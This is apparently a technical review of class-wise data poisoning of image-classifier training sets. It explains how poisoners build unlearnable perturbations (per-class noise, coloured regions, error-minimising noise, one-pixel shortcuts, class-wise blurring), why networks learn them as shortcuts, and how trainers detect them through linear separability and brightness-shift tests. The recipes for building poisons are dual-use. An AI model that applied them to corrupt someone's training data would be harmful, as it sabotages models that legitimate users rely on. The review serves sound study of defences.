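# Defences against class-wise data poisoning of training sets

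## What a class-wise poison does to a training set

Class-wise data poisoning alters a classifier's training images so that the classifier later fails on ordinary images. The poisoner chooses one small, fixed change for each class (a faint pattern for all the cats, a different one for all the trucks) and applies it to every training image with that label. The labels stay correct, and the images usually look much the same to a person. A neural network trained on them learns to recognise the patterns, which are easier to learn than the appearance of cats and trucks. Its accuracy on clean images, which lack the patterns, falls close to that of random guessing.

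Class-wise poisoning is a form of availability poisoning, which changes training data so that a model does badly in general. A correctly labelled dataset changed in this way is called an unlearnable dataset. Other kinds of poisoning have narrower aims. Some make a model misclassify one chosen image. A backdoor attack adds a trigger, such as a small sticker in the corner, to training images. The model then works normally on clean images but misclassifies test images to which the attacker has added the same trigger. With a class-wise poison, the attacker doesn't have to alter test images, because the model fails when the pattern is absent.

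### Sabotage and protection

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of training-data poisoning, describes an attacker who poisons data to make a system unusable for its legitimate users. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) points out that web scraping gives such an attacker an opening, because developers who collect images in bulk can pick up altered ones without knowing it.

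The other reason is to stop other people's models from learning from one's own pictures. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed that people add imperceptible noise to their photos before posting them, so that a company that scrapes the photos learns nothing useful from them. They trained a face recognition model on photos of 50 people with the noise and 10,525 people without it. The model recognised clean photos of the 50 only 16% of the time, against 86% for the others. Much of the later literature has the same purpose. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, survey this approach as one of several tools for image owners, but they find little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks.

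Class-wise poisons are used both to sabotage datasets and to protect them, so papers disagree about who is the attacker and who is the defender. Huang and colleagues call the image owner the "defender". Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023), in *CUDA*, also want to protect data, but they call the publisher of the poisoned images the "attacker" and the party that trains on them the "defender". In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) treat the unlearnable dataset as the defence and learning from it as the attack. It is safer to call the party that perturbs the data the poisoner and the party that wants to train a useful model on it the trainer. A defence is then anything the trainer does to get a useful model. The mathematics is the same whether the defence rescues a sabotaged dataset or strips the protection from somebody's holiday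 photos.

### The threat model

A training set contains n labelled images. Each image x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and each label y is one of K classes. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 pixels square with three colour channels, so d = 3,072 and K = 10. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

A class-wise poisoner replaces every image x with

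x′ = x + δ_y

where the subscript is the label. Ten vectors, δ₁ to δ₁₀, therefore poison all of CIFAR-10. A sample-wise poisoner uses x′ᵢ = xᵢ + δᵢ, with a separate vector for each of the 50,000 images. In both cases a perturbation budget ε usually caps the change to any single pixel value. The standard cap is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, which researchers in this field treat as invisible.

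In the setting of Huang and colleagues, the poisoner cannot interfere with training or change the images after releasing them. Most work also assumes that the poisoner can poison every training image, an assumption that *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) questions. The trainer sees only the poisoned images and their labels.

What the poisoner would ideally like to solve is a problem with two levels:

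maximise over δ: the average loss of the model θ(δ) on clean test images

where θ(δ) = the parameters θ that minimise Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ + δ_yᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here f is the network and L is the training loss. The lower line describes ordinary training, in which the trainer fits the network to the poisoned images as well as possible. In the upper line, the poisoner chooses the permitted perturbations that make this training produce the worst model on clean data. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, because scoring one candidate δ means training a network to completion. Poisoners use approximations instead, and several class-wise methods skip the optimisation altogether.

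### Why a shared pattern becomes a shortcut

A pattern shared by every image in a class is easy for a model to learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) popularised the term "shortcut" for a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the world. For example, a model that has learned to label green backgrounds as "cow" scores well on cows in grass but fails on a cow on a beach. A class-wise perturbation is a shortcut by construction, because it is identical in every image of a class and differs from class to class. Natural features vary more within a class, as cats do in pose and colour.

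Once the network has learned the poison's pattern, the loss is close to zero and the gradients are small, so further training does little to make it learn shapes. Measurements in *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) are consistent with this explanation. When training accuracy first reached 90%, the network's parameters had moved much less from their starting values on data with the paper's own class-wise poison than on clean data. The poisoned images still contained enough of their original content to be classified, since a network trained on clean images classified 99.52% of them correctly.

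After class-wise poisoning, the training and test data no longer come from the same distribution. Huang and colleagues make this point, and *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) also describes clean test images as out of distribution for the poisoned model.

Random noise can poison a training set if all the images in a class share the same noise. Huang and colleagues found that this was enough to stop a network from generalising. When they instead gave every image its own random noise of the same size, the network trained normally, because such noise carries no information about the label. A sample-wise poisoner therefore has to craft the noise.

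### How poisoners build the perturbations

The simplest class-wise poison is random noise. The poisoner generates one noise pattern per class, setting each of its d pixel values to +ε or −ε with equal probability. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) studies this version; other papers draw the values from a uniform or Gaussian distribution. Zhu, Yu and Gao generated the noise for CIFAR-10 in about three seconds. It works, but not reliably. ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image network, ended training at 11.02% clean test accuracy, while DenseNet-121, which has a different layout, ended at 80.63% on the same kind of poison. Even ResNet-18 reached 79.30% when the experimenters tried smaller learning rates and took the best accuracy during training instead of the final one.

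Coloured regions are a sturdier version of the same idea. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues divide the image into a grid and give each cell one random colour shift, again at +8/255 or −8/255 per channel. With four regions, each class gets its own arrangement of four 16 × 16 patches. Convolutional networks are biased towards local and low-frequency features, and flat patches suit that bias. The number of regions matters, as their results for ResNet-18 over 100 epochs (passes through the training data) show:

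| Regions | Highest clean test accuracy during training (%) | Final clean test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.83 | 74.79 |
| 2 | 34.96 | 31.14 |
| 4 | 24.51 | 11.45 |
| 16 | 24.54 | 20.32 |
| 64 | 33.21 | 13.00 |
| 1,024 (every pixel separate) | 66.58 | 11.64 |

A poison with one region does poorly, which may be partly because three channels with two possible values each allow only eight colours, too few for ten classes to have different ones. Separate noise for every pixel gives a low final accuracy, but the network learns a good deal about the images before it comes to rely on the noise. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) uses the same grid but draws the colours from a Gaussian, so "four regions" does not mean exactly the same poison in every paper.

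Class-wise error-minimising noise does involve optimisation. Huang and colleagues replace the poisoner's ideal objective with an easier one, in which the perturbation and the network both try to make the training loss small. The procedure alternates:

1. Train a source network for a few steps on the perturbed images.
2. Go through the images of each class k. Add the current δ_k to the image, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
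3. Clip the result so that it stays within ε of the original image, and carry the updated δ_k over to the next image of that class.
4. Return to step 1, and stop once the network's error rate falls below a preset threshold.

Since δ_k accumulates over many images, it becomes a pattern that makes class k easy to learn in general. Generating it required only 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Training on the poisoned data reduced ResNet-18's clean test accuracy from 94.95% to 16.42% on CIFAR-10, and from 70.50% to 3.95% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Early stopping is also less effective against this poison than against random noise. Zhu and colleagues tried four learning rates, and ResNet-18 never exceeded 49.03% accuracy at any point in training. Computing the poison took about 15 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 90 minutes for the sample-wise version.

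The one-pixel shortcut does not keep to the usual perturbation budget. For each class, Wu and colleagues pick one pixel position and one extreme colour, with every channel at 0 or 1, and set that pixel to that colour in every image of the class. CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 positions and 8 such colours, which gives 8,192 candidates per class. Each candidate's score is the average change it would make to the class's images divided by the variance of that change, so the score favours large, consistent changes. ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned set reached 15.56% accuracy on clean images. The poison is not strictly of the form x + δ_y, because the new colour is the same throughout the class but the amount added depends on the pixel's original value.

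Class-specific blurring does not use the additive formula. Sadasivan and colleagues give each class its own small filter, a 3 × 3 grid of weights for CIFAR-10. One randomly chosen weight is 1, and the other eight are random numbers between 0 and 0.3. The poisoner convolves each image with its class's filter, which replaces every pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbourhood, and then rescales the result to fit between 0 and 1. Images in a class share a filter, but the change it makes differs from image to image, so a trainer has no fixed vector to find and subtract. The changes are also large. In *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) measured an average size (Euclidean norm) of 6.63 per image, against 1.72 for the four-regions poison.

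Class-wise blurring does nearly all of its damage by linking each filter to a label, not by destroying detail. When Sadasivan and colleagues blurred all classes with the same filter, ResNet-18 still reached 90.47% accuracy on clean images, compared with 94.66% after clean training. With a separate filter for each class, it reached 18.48%.

### Borderline cases

Researchers use the label "class-wise" loosely, and the main source of confusion is linearly separable synthetic patterns (LSP). LSP is sample-wise, but people mistake it for class-wise because its perturbations cluster tightly by class. The method comes from *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, and an anonymised version of that work, *What Makes Your Data Unavailable To Deep Learning?* (2022), gives the full algorithm. For each class, the algorithm picks a corner of a high-dimensional cube and draws random points around it, one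 for each image in the class. It stretches each point into a patchwork of blocks, scales it down, and adds it to one image. Each training image therefore gets its own perturbation, and the paper sets its size limit specifically to preserve the variation within a class.

Sources also disagree on how to classify autoregressive perturbations, which use a different rule to generate noise for each class. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, which introduced them, classifies them as sample-wise, while Kim and Sandoval-Segura list them as class-wise because each class has its own rule. They are sample-wise by the definition above.

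An additive class-wise poison adds the same perturbation, δ_y, to every image in class y. A trainer who obtains the clean original of one image can subtract it from the poisoned copy to recover δ_y, then subtract δ_y from every other image in that class to clean it. *What Makes Your Data Unavailable To Deep Learning?* gives this as a reason to prefer a different perturbation for each image.

### Why the trainer does not notice

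Developers normally set aside part of their data as a validation set and judge the model on it. If the dataset is poisoned, the validation images come from the same source as the training images and carry the same patterns. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 with random ±ε noise scored 100.0% on poisoned validation images and 10.46% on clean ones. A network trained with sixteen coloured regions scored 100.0% and 15.27%. The trainer sees only the poisoned validation score, which suggests that training succeeded, although it is higher than models usually reach on CIFAR-10.

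This also makes early stopping less useful as a defence. The high mid-training accuracies in the table above were measured on clean test images. A trainer with only poisoned validation images cannot see that peak and would have no reason to stop there. A modest number of images known to be clean would let the trainer find the peak and stop near it.

### Swapping the perturbations

Failure on clean images does not by itself prove that a poisoned model has learned the perturbation. To test whether it has, Kim and Sandoval-Segura added perturbations to test images and ran them through networks trained on poisoned CIFAR-10. Each image received the perturbation for its own class, for the next class, or for a class picked at random. If a network relies only on the perturbation, its accuracy in these three cases should be 100%, 0% and 10% (1/K, where K is the number of classes).

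| Training poison | Own class's perturbation (%) | Next class's perturbation (%) | Random class's perturbation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four regions | 99.99 | 0.25 | 10.42 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 86.33 | 0.86 | 12.41 |
| Class-specific blurring | 93.17 | 6.38 | 14.88 |
| Autoregressive | 100 | 0 | 10.40 |

The middle column is the most informative. A network that had learned both the pattern and the picture would also do well on the own-class test, but it should still get a fair number of images right when the pattern points to the wrong class. With four regions, the tested network gets only one in four hundred right. With blurring, image content still seems to have some influence, though Sadasivan and colleagues found a cleaner split in a similar test on their own model, which scored 99.91% with the right filters and 2.53% with the filters permuted.

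Other groups have found the same thing with different tests. Zhu and colleagues added a perturbation from one class to an image from another and recorded which label the network predicted. For both random noise and class-wise error-minimising noise, it predicted the perturbation's label 100.0% of the time. It also scored 100.0% on the perturbations alone. Wu and colleagues shuffled the perturbations among the images of their one-pixel dataset, and the network predicted the perturbation's label in 72.43% of cases. The method probably explains part of this lower figure, since adding one image's pixel difference to a different image does not reproduce the exact colour that the network had learned.

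These tests show what the finished network bases its answers on, but it may still have learned something about the pictures. The 2023 study by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues froze poisoned networks at various points in training and fitted only a new final layer, using 5,000 clean images. With class-wise random noise, the best checkpoint reached 66.79% clean test accuracy, compared with 35.97% for a network with random, untrained features. Four regions gave 48.09% and the one-pixel shortcut 47.70%, so useful features had formed there as well, at least for part of the training. Class-wise error-minimising noise gave only 34.09%, slightly below the untrained features.

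## Why class-wise perturbations can be found by a linear model

The swapping tests show that a poisoned network bases its answers on the perturbation. For most of these poisons, a linear model can also learn to classify by the perturbation, so the trainer can find the pattern with little compute.

A linear model has, for each class k, a list of d weights w_k and one offset b_k. It gives an image x the score

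⟨w_k, x⟩ + b_k

where ⟨w_k, x⟩, the inner product, means multiplying each pixel value by its weight and adding up the results. The class with the highest score wins. A labelled set is linearly separable if some choice of weights and offsets classifies every item in it correctly. Such a model is poor at recognising cats, which can appear anywhere in a picture and in any colour. It is well suited to a pattern that occupies the same pixels every time.

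### Separable perturbations

*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* reported the first evidence. The paper describes training simple models on the perturbations from several poisons, without the images, with each perturbation labelled by the class of the image it came from. The poisons had little in common. Some lower the training loss, while others are adversarial examples, which raise the loss of a trained network or push it towards a wrong label. Yet a linear model fitted 100% of the perturbations in four of five cases and 91.5% in the fifth. The same kind of model fitted only 49.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

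The researchers rebuilt three of the poisons with tanh, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and linear models still fitted between 92.7% and 100% of the perturbations. They ran this test because the poisoners' networks all contained ReLU units, which make a network's output piecewise linear in its input and so could have produced the original result.

Additive class-wise perturbations can be shown to be linearly separable without an experiment. A linear model can use each class's perturbation δ_k as that class's weights, and minus half the perturbation's squared length as the offset. The model then always gives the highest score to the class whose perturbation is nearest to the input, so it labels δ_y as y. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore call class-wise perturbations trivially separable, provided that no two classes share one.

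### From perturbations to images

A trainer has only the poisoned images, so those images need to be separable. Separable perturbations do not guarantee this, because the original picture could easily mask the faint pattern.

Zhu and colleagues proved a result about the images for class-wise random ±ε noise. For N images in C classes, their Theorem 1 states that the poisoned set is linearly separable with probability at least

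1 − NC(2 exp(−dε²/18) + exp(−d/32))

The probability refers to the random draw of the noise, and the images can be anything. Zhu and colleagues prove it by constructing a linear rule and bounding the chance that it fails:

1. Use the noise patterns themselves as the weights, with no offsets. On a poisoned image x + δ_y, class k then scores ⟨δ_k, x⟩ + ⟨δ_k, δ_y⟩.
2. For the correct class, ⟨δ_y, δ_y⟩ is exactly dε², because each of the d entries squares to ε².
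3. For a wrong class, ⟨δ_k, δ_y⟩ is a sum of d terms that are +ε² or −ε² at random, so most of them cancel. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard limit on how far a function of many independent random quantities strays from its average, shows that this sum reaches dε²/4 with probability at most exp(−d/32).
4. The image's contribution, ⟨δ_k, x⟩, is also a sum with random signs. By the same inequality, its size reaches dε²/3 with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/18).
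5. If none of these sums reaches its limit, the correct class scores more than dε² − dε²/3, which is 8/12 of dε². Every wrong class scores less than dε²/3 + dε²/4, which is 7/12 of dε². The correct class wins.
6. Adding up the chances of failure over all classes and all images gives the bound.

The pattern's match with itself grows in proportion to the number of pixels, d, while the interference from the image grows only with the square root of d. The pattern can therefore be detected with enough pixels, however faint it is.

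### The bound for CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10 at the standard budget, d = 3,072, ε = 8/255, N = 50,000 and C = 10. This makes dε² 3.02 and dε²/18 0.168, so 2 exp(−dε²/18) is 1.69. The other exponential, about 10⁻⁴², is negligible. The theorem's lower bound on the probability is therefore 1 − 500,000 × 1.69, or about −845,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative.

The bound rises above zero only when d exceeds about 253,000, the size of a colour image about 290 pixels square. A 99% guarantee requires d to be about 337,000. For the bound to rise above zero at CIFAR-10's image size, the noise would have to grow to about 73/255, which is nine times the standard budget and plainly visible.

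Zhu and colleagues nevertheless tried the proof's rule on CIFAR-10, with the noise patterns as weights and ε = 8/255. It misclassified only 37 of the 50,000 poisoned images. The rule therefore does not quite separate the set, but a linear model that they trained on the poisoned images reached 100.0% accuracy.

The gap between theorem and experiment comes from slack in the proof. Step 4 has to hold for every possible image, including a pure white one, for which the interference has a standard deviation of ε√d = 1.74, but the proof works only up to 1.01. Real photographs are darker and interfere less. Step 6 adds up 50,000 probabilities of failure as if the failures never overlapped, although photographs resemble one another and a given draw of noise tends to work for most of them or for few. The proof also considers one fixed rule, while training can search for a better one. The bound's failure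 to guarantee separability is therefore not evidence against it. For images of this size, the theorem explains the mechanism, but the evidence that it works is experimental.

The theorem is also of limited use at higher resolutions, because a linear model can usually fit any labels, including those of clean data, when each image has more values than the dataset has images. With 50,000 images, the bound becomes informative at 253,000 values per image, where separability would no longer distinguish a poisoned set from a clean one. The theorem is more useful for very large datasets, because the required d grows only with the logarithm of NC. For a million images in a thousand classes, d is about 392,000, which is less than the number of images.

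Theorem 2 extends the bound to patterns made of k coloured regions, each with one random value of +ε or −ε, by replacing d with k in both exponents. This bound is even weaker in practice, since researchers use 4 or 16 regions and the formula would need about 253,000. The proof's rule should also do badly here, because one random sign covers a whole block of pixels, so the interference from a bright image can be several times larger than the pattern's own 3.02. Yet Zhu and colleagues' trained linear model fitted 99.87% of CIFAR-10 images with 16 regions. It probably succeeded because training can put weight where natural images vary little, for instance on the step in colour along the border between two regions.

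### What linear models achieve on poisoned images

Three groups have trained linear models on poisoned CIFAR-10 images and reported the training accuracy: Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Hapuarachchi and Xiong. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) studies the neural tangent generalisation attack (NTGA), a sample-wise poison computed from a mathematical approximation of very wide networks. The table also includes robust error-minimising noise, a version designed to survive adversarial training, and error-maximising noise, which consists of adversarial examples.

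| Training images | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (%) | Zhu and colleagues (%) | Hapuarachchi and Xiong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.94 | 46.53 | 48.04 |
| Class-wise random noise | 100 | 100 | – |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 100 | 100 | – |
| Coloured regions (4 or 16) | 100 (4) | 99.87 (16) | – |
| One-pixel shortcut | 100 | – | 100 |
| Linearly separable synthetic patterns | 100 | – | 100 |
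| Sample-wise error-minimising noise | 100 | 99.99 | – |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 77.21 | 78.49 | 77.82 |
| Error-maximising noise | 62.40 | 82.48 | 76.12 |
| NTGA | 31.48 | – | 99.79 |
| Autoregressive | 53.97 | – | 48.75 |

In the class-wise rows, a linear model fits roughly half of the clean images and essentially all of the poisoned ones. The clean figures differ by a few points from group to group, presumably because of differences in optimisation. Each is a lower limit on how many images the best linear model could fit.

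The pattern holds on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues' linear model fitted 31.71% of clean images, 99.86% of those with class-wise random noise and 98.39% of those with the 16-region poison. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images, it fitted 49.38% of clean images and at least 99.5% with either poison. The model fitted a larger share of clean images on TinyImageNet despite the additional classes, which may be an early sign of the dimension problem described above.

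Robust error-minimising noise shows why perturbations and images need to be measured separately. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted its perturbations almost perfectly, but all three groups fitted only 77% to 78% of the images that carried them. The NTGA row is harder to explain, because one group found nearly perfect separability and another found less than for clean data. The lower figure is more doubtful, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy on NTGA data by removing directions that a linear model had found.

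None of these fits includes class-specific blurring, and the inner-product argument does not carry over to it, because blurring adds no fixed δ_y.

Separability also depends on the size of the perturbation. Zhu and colleagues varied the budget for three poisons and measured how many CIFAR-10 images a linear model could fit:

| Poison | No poison (%) | 1/255 (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) |
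|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen regions | 46.53 | 67.85 | 89.06 | 98.32 | 99.87 |
| Sample-wise error-minimising noise | 46.53 | 76.63 | 93.15 | 99.87 | 99.99 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 46.53 | 55.44 | 61.29 | 69.03 | 78.49 |

A linear model fits nearly every image perturbed with a sixteen-region pattern, even at half the usual perturbation budget. To make a class-wise pattern too faint for a linear model to find, a poisoner would have to go well below even that budget.

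A high score indicates that a pattern is present, and the weights show roughly what it looks like. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues displayed the weights as images, those from class-wise poisoned data resembled the perturbations, including the single altered pixel of the one-pixel shortcut. Weights from clean data looked like blurred versions of the classes. Orthogonal projection removes the directions defined by these weights.

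This assumes that the pattern stays in place. Zhu and colleagues found that random crops and flips, which are common in training, easily break linear separability. A linear model attaches each weight to one pixel position, so a shifted pattern no longer lines up with the weights.

### A poison that is not linearly separable

A poison can work without linearly separable perturbations, although early results suggested otherwise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear model on autoregressive perturbations alone and reached only 39.58% training accuracy, compared with 53.88% on clean images. The other perturbations they tested were almost perfectly separable. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on the autoregressive poison reached only 13.77% clean test accuracy.

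An autoregressive rule starts from random values and computes each new noise value as a fixed weighted sum of nearby values it has already generated. Two images of the same class therefore receive noise that follows the same rule but looks different. A given pixel may become brighter in one image and darker in the other, so a fixed weight on that pixel does little to help a linear model identify the class.

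A convolutional network, by contrast, slides small filters across the whole image. A filter matched to the rule can detect the relation between neighbouring values wherever it occurs and whatever the starting values were. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* demonstrates this with a small convolutional network that separates the perturbations by class, using parameters the researchers set by hand without any training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that "simple" may describe effective perturbations better than "linearly separable".

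A linear model can hardly detect the autoregressive noise in the images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted 53.97% of the poisoned images and 53.94% of the clean ones, and Hapuarachchi and Xiong found a similarly small difference. A trainer who relies on linear fits alone would mistake this dataset for a clean one. Autoregressive noise is a sample-wise poison, however, and a poisoner who adds one fixed vector per class cannot use random starting values to hide that vector.

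Separability is not quite sufficient for a successful poison, although *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* describes it that way. The pattern must also survive the way the network is trained. The paper does have strong evidence for its view. Its synthetic patterns, made of blocks of pixels, took under three seconds to generate, and ResNet-18 trained on them reached 13.54% clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.93% for error-minimising noise that took about an hour to compute. But when the same separable construction was used with an independent value for every pixel instead of blocks, clean accuracy stayed high under training with ordinary crops and flips.

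### Poisons built with a linear classifier

If deep networks fall for patterns that a linear model can learn, a poisoner may not need a deep network to design them. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, put this into practice. Their method first trains a linear classifier f, without offsets, on the clean images. It then starts each image's perturbation δ from random noise and adjusts it to minimise

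λ · CE( f(δ), y ) + (1 − λ) · KL( f(x − δ), uniform )

with λ = 0.9. The first term, a cross-entropy loss, is small when the classifier can read the label y from the perturbation alone. The second term measures how far the classifier's prediction for x − δ is from giving every class the same probability, so minimising it hides the image's own content from a linear model. After each step the method clips δ to the usual 8/255. The poisoner publishes x − δ, and a network trained on it learns to associate the negative of each perturbation with the label.

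The method is formally sample-wise, but its perturbations should be similar within a class. The first term of the objective has nine-tenths of the weight, and its gradient depends on the label and the current perturbation, not on the image.

The CIFAR-10 perturbations took about 40 seconds to produce, compared with 1,650 seconds for error-minimising noise and more than 15 hours for the robust version. ResNet-18 reached 12.77% clean test accuracy after training on the poisoned data, compared with 92.11% after clean training. Four other networks reached between 14% and 21%. ResNet-18 reached 2.11% on CIFAR-100 and 2.26% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In Liu and colleagues' swapping test, ResNet-18 predicted the perturbation's label 96.36% of the time. The architecture of the poisoner's model evidently matters little, since perturbations made with a classifier that has no hidden layers can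 mislead networks that have dozens of hidden layers.

### Explanations beyond the shortcut

Liu and colleagues propose that poisons work by making deep networks behave more like linear models, which have too little capacity to learn what a cat looks like. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel of a test image by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The closer a network is to linear, the more this step should reduce its accuracy. They trained some networks on CIFAR-10 with half of the images poisoned and others on clean images only. For all eight poisons, the step reduced accuracy more in the partly poisoned networks. At 1/255 per pixel, the additional loss of accuracy ranged from 9.6 to 25.4 percentage points. It was 25.2 points for the autoregressive poison, although that poison's perturbations are not linearly separable.

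This evidence is suggestive but indirect. A network that has learned to rely on faint patterns will be easy to mislead with other faint patterns, whether or not it has become more linear. The networks in this comparison had also not failed. ResNet-18 still reached 89.73% accuracy on unaltered test images when half of the data was poisoned by Liu and colleagues' own method, so any loss of capacity had not stopped it from learning.

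The same paper contains a short theorem on such partly poisoned sets. Let α be the poisoned share of the data, η the learning rate, and L_c the average loss on the clean images. If the gradients from clean and poisoned images are perpendicular, one small training step changes the clean loss by

−η(1 − α)‖∇L_c‖²

If the gradients are perpendicular, the poisoned images slow down learning from the clean ones but do not undo it. This follows in a line of algebra from the assumption of perpendicular gradients, which Liu and colleagues checked experimentally. It also fits their accuracy measurements. A network trained on only the clean 40% of the images reached 88.56% accuracy, and adding the other 60% in poisoned form made almost no difference. The theorem explains why an incomplete poison is weak, but not why a network learns the pattern rather than the picture.

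Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, look for the explanation in the shape of the training loss. For each layer of a network, they measure the largest change in loss that a small change to the layer's weights can cause. On most poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 this quantity was low, meaning that the network was in a flat region where further updates achieved little. They then counted the parameters above a threshold and divided by the count for clean training. The ratio was 0.187 for error-minimising noise and 0.157 for the one-pixel shortcut. But on the 100-class ImageNet subset, the one-pixel shortcut had a ratio of 1.430, although test accuracy was only 3.30%. Flatness therefore does not reliably accompany the low test accuracy it is supposed to explain. Where it does occur, it may be a consequence of the shortcut.

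These poisons do little harm on Taskonomy, a dataset whose images carry labels for several tasks, including segmentation and depth estimation. The shortcut account predicts roughly this result, although Ye and colleagues raise it as another objection to that account. A pattern that reveals the class of a scene carries no information about how far away each point in it is, so learning the pattern does not help a network estimate depth.

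## Tests for a poisoned dataset and for poisoned images within it

Poisoned images are unusually easy to fit, so a trainer can look for poisoning by checking whether a dataset is easier to learn than it should be. Zhu and colleagues developed two tests based on this idea, each of which classifies a whole dataset as poisoned or not. Other methods test images individually, which is harder but lets the trainer identify which ones to remove or clean.

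### Fitting a simple model

The first test builds directly on linear separability:

1. Take a linear model, or a two-layer network whose hidden layer has as many units as an image has values (3,072 for CIFAR-10).
2. Train it on the suspect dataset with the given labels.
3. Measure its accuracy on those same training images.
4. Flag the dataset as poisoned if the accuracy is above 0.7.

Zhu and colleagues used a two-layer network to detect poisons that a linear model cannot fit. They did not add a third layer because a three-layer network fits clean images so well that clean and poisoned sets become hard to tell apart.

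### Shifting the brightness

The second test uses a full-sized network:

1. Split the suspect dataset at random into a training part and a validation part.
2. Add the same constant, either +0.5 or −0.5, to every pixel value in the training part. Leave the validation part alone.
3. Train a ResNet-18 on the shifted images, without augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes during training).
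4. Flag the dataset if the network's accuracy on the unshifted validation images is above 0.7.

A shift of 0.5 is about sixteen times the usual perturbation budget, yet it barely affects networks trained on most poisons. Zhu and colleagues explain that the shift destroys the features of the picture and spares those of the poison. "Destroys" is a little strong, since a network trained on shifted clean CIFAR-10 images still classifies 42% to 49% of unshifted ones correctly, more than four times the rate of random guessing. The test measures whether what a network learned at one brightness still works at another. With a shift of only +0.2, Zhu and colleagues measured 75.69% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, so the test would have wrongly flagged it as poisoned.

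### Results by poison

The full version of the paper covers 18 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The table gives the clean set and ten of these. Two of the ten are new here: adversarially inducing noise, which targets adversarial training, and contrastive poisoning, which targets networks that learn from images without labels.

| Dataset | Linear model (%) | Two-layer network (%) | Shift of −0.5 (%) | Shift of +0.5 (%) |
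|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.53 | 57.33 | 49.08 | 42.12 |
| Class-wise random noise | 100.0 | 99.13 | 100.0 | 99.84 |
| Four regions | 97.15 | 99.82 | 98.74 | 99.84 |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 100.0 | 99.66 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 99.94 | 99.78 | 98.66 | 85.13 |
| Class-specific blurring | 97.89 | 80.40 | 13.62 | 25.08 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 78.49 | 99.41 | 99.10 | 99.40 |
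| NTGA | 97.39 | 99.13 | 90.82 | 95.26 |
| Autoregressive | 46.96 | 96.75 | 90.96 | 99.98 |
| Adversarially inducing noise | 53.37 | 98.94 | 86.25 | 75.48 |
| Contrastive poisoning | 47.49 | 56.87 | 81.31 | 78.28 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the linear model misses the autoregressive poison, the adversarially inducing noise and contrastive poisoning. The two-layer network misses only contrastive poisoning, and each brightness shift misses only class-specific blurring. A trainer who runs both the two-layer test and the −0.5 shift would catch all 18 poisons by treating a flag from either as a warning.

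For class-wise poisons, the linear model is the best of the four. It fitted at least 97% of the images in every class-wise case, while the two-layer network fitted only 80.40% of the blurred images. On CIFAR-100, the linear model fitted at least 98% of the images with class-wise noise or coloured regions, and the two-layer network fitted between 84% and 89%.

The linear result for blurring is surprising, because blurring adds no fixed pattern to an image. The result may come from the image borders, which this kind of blurring darkens. The brightness test fails on the same poison, with scores far below those of clean data. Perhaps the network recognises each filter partly from the image's overall brightness, which the shift changes. The NTGA figure agrees with Hapuarachchi and Xiong's nearly perfect fit, described earlier, and makes the much lower figure from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues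 look even more like an outlier.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Zhu and colleagues counted mistakes at different thresholds across three clean datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet) and 30 poisoned versions of them. Each cell gives the number of clean sets flagged, then the number of poisoned sets missed.

| Test | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
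| Linear model | 3 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 13 |
| Two-layer network | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 9 |
| Shift of −0.5 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 3 |
| Shift of +0.5 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 8 |

A few of the counts at 0.8 and 0.9 differ by one or two from what the individual results imply, but the pattern is clear. The −0.5 shift is the least sensitive to the choice of threshold, with no false alarms and one miss at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8. The six sets that the linear model misses at 0.7 all contain sample-wise poisons.

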